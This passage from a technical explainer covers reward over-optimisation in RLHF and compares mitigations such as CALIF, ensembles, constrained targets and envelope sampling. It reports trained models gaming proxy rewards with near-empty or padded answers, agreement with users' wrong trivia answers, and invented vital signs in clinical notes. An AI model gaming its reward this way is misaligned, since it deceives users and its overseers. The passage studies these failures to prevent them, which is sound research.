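With the quality score, the model lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 12.2, but it gained only 4.5 points on IFBench instead of 19.1. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, and more training might have raised compliance further.

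The threshold works like the cap on the letter count. A response with a score of 12 earns no more than one with a score of 8, so there is little incentive to produce strange text with extreme scores. Training still rewards raising weak answers just above 7, and padding might be enough to do that if the reward model overrates long answers.

### Rewarding likelihood

A separate reward model takes up memory and slows training. Many runs already keep a frozen reference model, however, and Yoon and colleagues looked for a way to measure quality with it. Their use of Bayes' rule had shown that the rule checks leave out one factor, the probability of the response y given the request x alone. The reference model can supply that factor if it sees the request without the rules. Yoon and colleagues average its logarithm over the response's tokens, so that length alone doesn't lower the result:

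$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Another option is to add a bonus for likely text. In one experiment, any response that earned points from the rule checks also earned 0.1 × exp(ℓ). For the small Qwen model, average ℓ rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which raises a typical bonus from about 0.02 to 0.05 points. However, the answers in this run grew long and repetitive. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

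A bonus of 0.03 points could do so much damage because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Once all eight responses in a group pass the check, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards. The usual version of GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies small differences.

Likelihood rewards can work when other terms restrict the text. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, trained a model to change the style of short sentences, for example by turning a complaint about a bland pizza into praise. Each token's reward was a weighted sum of three scores:

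$$r_t = 2.0 \times \text{style} + 1.0 \times \text{content} + 0.5 \times \text{fluency}$$

The fluency reward was each token's probability under a separate language model. The content score rose when a short sequence of words from the output also appeared near the same position in the original sentence, and fell when it didn't. Human raters scored the trained models higher on style, content and fluency than the models they started from. The fluency reward may have done no visible harm because a loop of repeated words would have lost points for content.

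### CALIF: a bonus between two limits

Yoon and colleagues' solution is CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following. It rewards likelihoods within a normal range instead of the highest possible likelihood. Before training, the reference model writes one answer to the request with its rules and another to the request alone. The researchers then calculate ℓ for both answers, using only the request. The first answer gives a lower limit, ℓ₀, and the second an upper limit, ℓ₁. With V now the share of rules that a response follows, the reward is

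$$r = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ V + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[V > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

The bonus α is 0.1, and the symbol **1** means a response gets the bonus only if it follows at least one rule. Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.7, and three responses follow every rule. A one-word answer with ℓ = −5 earns 1 point, an ordinary answer with ℓ = −1 earns 1.1, and a repetitive one with ℓ = −0.4 earns nothing. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no response gets a bonus, but those above ℓ₁ still earn nothing.

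The next table shows what happened to the small Qwen model when the researchers removed or moved the limits.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule reward | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
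| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF with a narrower range | 28.67 | 4.04 | −1.47 | 582 |
| CALIF with a wider range | 30.67 | 4.00 | −1.36 | 511 |

Without the lower limit, very short answers returned. Without the upper limit, answers grew longer and their quality fell, though less than with the direct bonus. The exact limits mattered little, and quality held up for every bonus size α from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's scaling may explain why even the smallest bonus worked.

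Across all five model settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, to 34.64, and kept response quality at 4.59. The rule reward alone added 17.95 points, so CALIF loses more than half of the compliance gain. Some of that loss matters little, because part of the rule reward's gain came from nearly empty answers. But the upper limit may also reduce useful compliance. A single sampled answer sets the limit, so a good response that follows every rule can get no reward just because that sample was unusually improbable.

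One user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The model trained on the rule reward wrote one sentence about objects moving near the speed of light, then restated the rule in a second. That answer got a rating of 2. The model trained with CALIF explained time dilation and length contraction, and its answer got a 7.

CALIF also beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on the three benchmarks that measure usefulness and meaning as well as format, compared with 14 for the rule reward. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol picked CALIF's answers over those from the rule reward about 78% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

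Yoon and colleagues then replaced the likelihood test with a model judge. A response earned the same bonus of 0.1 if it followed at least one rule and its rating was above the judge's average. The judge was either the starting model or a stronger model with 30 billion parameters.

| Reward | Tülu: constraint satisfaction | Tülu: response quality | Qwen3-4B with thinking: constraint satisfaction | Qwen3-4B with thinking: response quality |
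|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

Using the judges usually led to higher ratings for quality, partly because the judges had the same grading instructions as the final test. CALIF led to better compliance and beat both judges on most of the other measures. It also takes less compute, since it needs no judge and adds at most one pass through the reference model for each response.

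CALIF relies on the reference model answering the request well when there are no rules. It also measures only whether a response is about as predictable as a normal answer, so a fluent answer with the wrong date can earn the full bonus. A model could also exploit the bonus by padding its response, because ℓ is an average. If 20 strange tokens average −5 and 180 tokens of boilerplate average −0.5, the whole response averages −0.95, which falls inside the example range. The experiments don't show models doing this, but longer training might encourage it.

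### Mixing in ordinary text

CALIF evaluates responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that those prompts never use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report such losses in OpenAI's InstructGPT project. After training on human preferences, GPT-3 got worse at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP tests), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English.

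Their remedy was to continue ordinary language-model training during reinforcement learning. The full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

with β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. The model trained on eight passages of GPT-3's original pretraining text for every response it wrote.

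Apart from a constant, the last term equals −γ times the KL divergence from the pretraining text to the policy, so it is also a KL penalty. The ordinary penalty applies when the policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, whereas this one applies when the policy gives a low probability to text that people wrote. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English, so its French, for example, could get worse without much effect on the ordinary penalty. A sample of web text contains some French, so the extra term penalizes the model for getting worse at predicting it.

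Mixing in this text reduced the drop in scores on every test. The model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead worked less well, because the reward fell substantially and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference. Human raters liked the answers about as much with the extra text as without it, so the method mainly protected the model's other skills.

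A model can predict web pages well and still give bad answers to users, because it can learn to treat the two kinds of text differently. Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that a distinctive prompt can limit a habit to the contexts where that prompt appears, and testing on pretraining text wouldn't reveal a habit that appears only in chat responses. Mixed training can also fail late in the run, as it did in the translation game.

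### Stopping early

If true quality rises before it falls, a developer can stop training near the peak. The direct way is to pause now and then, collect fresh human ratings, and stop when the ratings decline. Careful annotation cost five dollars a pair in *PRIMEAPE*, so twenty checks of 200 pairs each would cost 20,000 dollars. Each check would also have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for some time.

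*InfoRM* (2024) proposes a warning sign of over-optimisation that takes fewer resources to check. Its reward model compresses each response into an internal representation meant to keep only what matters to people's preferences, and the warning sign is an indicator calculated from these representations. The paper reports that the indicator worked on a wide range of datasets. The indicator may miss faults that the reward model doesn't represent.

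Early stopping works less well with several rewards. If one reward stops being useful after 1,000 steps and another after 3,000, any single stopping point will be too late for the first or too early for the second.

### A target for each reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) gave each reward its own target in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured word overlap between the model's reply and a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity, so their results don't show what people would have preferred.

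Training on either reward alone made quality rise and then fall. Moskovitz and colleagues call the turning point a *proxy point*. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated. The researchers then looked for the policy closest to the original model that hit both targets:

$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] = \theta_i \text{ for each reward } i$$

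In practice, each reward gets a weight ξᵢ that changes during training:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\xi}\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

A reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. A second version treated the targets as minimums, so the weights could not go below zero. It overshot the intent target and finished slightly worse, but both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights. The version with exact targets also held up better when training lasted three times as long.

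The targets need to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they set them 10% too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. Finding the targets took ten preliminary runs. A search that adjusted them within a single run saved much of that computation, but it still had to consult the true measure of quality repeatedly.

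In the letter example, the developer can set a target instead of guessing β. With a target of 25 e's, the closest policy writes e-rich prose more than 99.9% of the time. The same policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.44.

However, unlike a cap, a target for the average doesn't limit any single response. With a target of 50 e's, the closest policy writes e-rich prose two-thirds of the time and "eeee…" the other third. Even 25 can be a bad target if gibberish is more probable. If "eeee…" had a log-probability of −100, the closest policy would average exactly 25 by writing ordinary prose about 85% of the time and gibberish about 15%, so hardly any response would be what the developer wanted.

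Later work applies constraints in other ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to one learned reward model, and finds the target by training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises a main reward while requiring a minimum score on others. For writing rules, that could mean maximising compliance while keeping a quality score at its starting level. The paper also addresses a limitation that Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged in their method, which guarantees convergence only for an average over training and not for the final policy a developer would use.

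### Combining several reward models

A better proxy would reduce the need for these safeguards. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models should mostly give ordinary answers similar scores, but an answer that exploits an error in one model may get ordinary scores from the other four.

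The researchers tested three ways to combine the scores. They took the average, took the lowest, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |
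| Flawed | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.99 |

The average still favours the flawed answer because of one very high score. The other two methods choose the good answer.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model to measure true quality and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels and best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation, but the other two ways of combining them did not. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75% with noisy labels and about 30% with clean ones.

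Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its models reduced over-optimisation, but removed it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with β = 0.01. A single reward model needed a much stronger penalty, β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Five reward models also take more memory and computation than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by using one model with three separate output layers, and reports gold scores similar to those from three full models.

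Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism about the reward. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) extends this idea by looking for the best policy under an adversarially chosen reward model. It shows that adding an ordinary supervised loss to preference training implicitly does the same, which offers one reason imitation can protect against errors in a reward.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. If those comparisons favoured long answers, all five scores would probably rise with length, and the low disagreement would make the inflated scores look reliable.

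### Choosing which outputs to label

New labels can correct shared errors, but only if they cover the outputs that the proxy gets wrong. In Gans's example, the most overrated output made up only 2% of what the model wrote before training. A developer who labelled 20 typical outputs would have about a 67% chance of missing it.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied which outputs an expert should label before training begins. Let h be true quality, r the proxy after the developer has corrected it using the labels, and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs came. They measure the loss by comparing a policy trained on r with one trained on h, counting both true quality and the KL penalty, and prove that

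$$\text{loss} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h - r)$$

The variance measures how much error remains on the kinds of outputs in the labelled sample. C(ρ) measures how much more common an output could become after training than it was in that sample. If an output made up one in a thousand labelled outputs and a trained policy could produce it half the time, C(ρ) would be at least 500.

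The developer doesn't know h, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both true quality and the corrected proxy are fairly close to the original proxy. For each output, they find the highest probability that a policy trained on any reward in this range could give it. They then rescale these maximum probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting distribution, called the *envelope*, minimizes the worst-case C(ρ).

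The calculation is simple if any single score could be wrong by up to S points relative to the others. With p for an output's probability after training on the original proxy, its maximum is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-S/\beta}}$$

Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and S is twice β. Their maximum probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.45, so the rarer output would make up about 31% of the labelled sample instead of 10%. To draw this sample, the developer can first train a policy on the flawed proxy, generate outputs from it, and keep the rarer ones more often. The developer therefore studies a reward-hacking model before training the real one.

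The first experiment used trivia questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The original model repeated the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising for a judge that rewarded agreement raised that figure to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's scores with true ones wherever they had labels. With 256 labels for the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all those answers were correct and revealed little about the judge. With 256 labels from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%.

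The second experiment was closer to ordinary writing. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when Qwen3-4B had invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra served as the expert, and another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's grading instructions.

| Training | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the expert model |
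|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained models scored higher for completeness, but only the one trained with typical notes did so by inventing many more measurements. Envelope sampling mainly prevented harm here, since quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. No doctors reviewed the notes, and the trivia experiment calculated the best policy exactly instead of training one, so the method still needs to be tested with human experts and in a longer run of reinforcement learning.

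The assumption about the size of the proxy's errors is also hard to check. If the judge overrates some outputs by much more than the developer allowed for, the envelope may include too few of them. The developer may also fail to correct a fault that the labels reveal, for example because the new grading instructions are too vague.

### How the methods compare

These methods can work together, as Coste and colleagues found with an ensemble and a small KL penalty. The last column of the table includes risks that follow from how a method works, even if no one has yet observed them in an experiment.

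| Method | What it needs | What it protects | How it can fail or be exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score with a threshold | A reward model or model judge | The qualities that the scorer measures | Weak answers that the scorer overrates, such as padded ones |
| CALIF | A reference model that answers well without the rules | Normal wording and length, and often content | Fluent false statements, or predictable padding around strange text |
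| Mixing in pretraining text | A large supply of ordinary text | Skills that the training prompts rarely use | Bad habits that appear only in responses to users |
| Early stopping | Repeated measurements of true quality | Quality gained before the downturn | Faults that the measurements miss or detect too late |
| A target for each reward | A good estimate of where each reward stops being useful | The balance between rewards | A mixture of good and terrible answers with the right average |
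| Reward-model ensemble | Several reward models and, for reinforcement learning, a small KL penalty | Quality when a single reward model makes an error | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Envelope sampling | Expert labels and a trial policy trained on the flawed proxy | Quality when the proxy overrates rare outputs | Errors larger than the developer assumed, or poor corrections |
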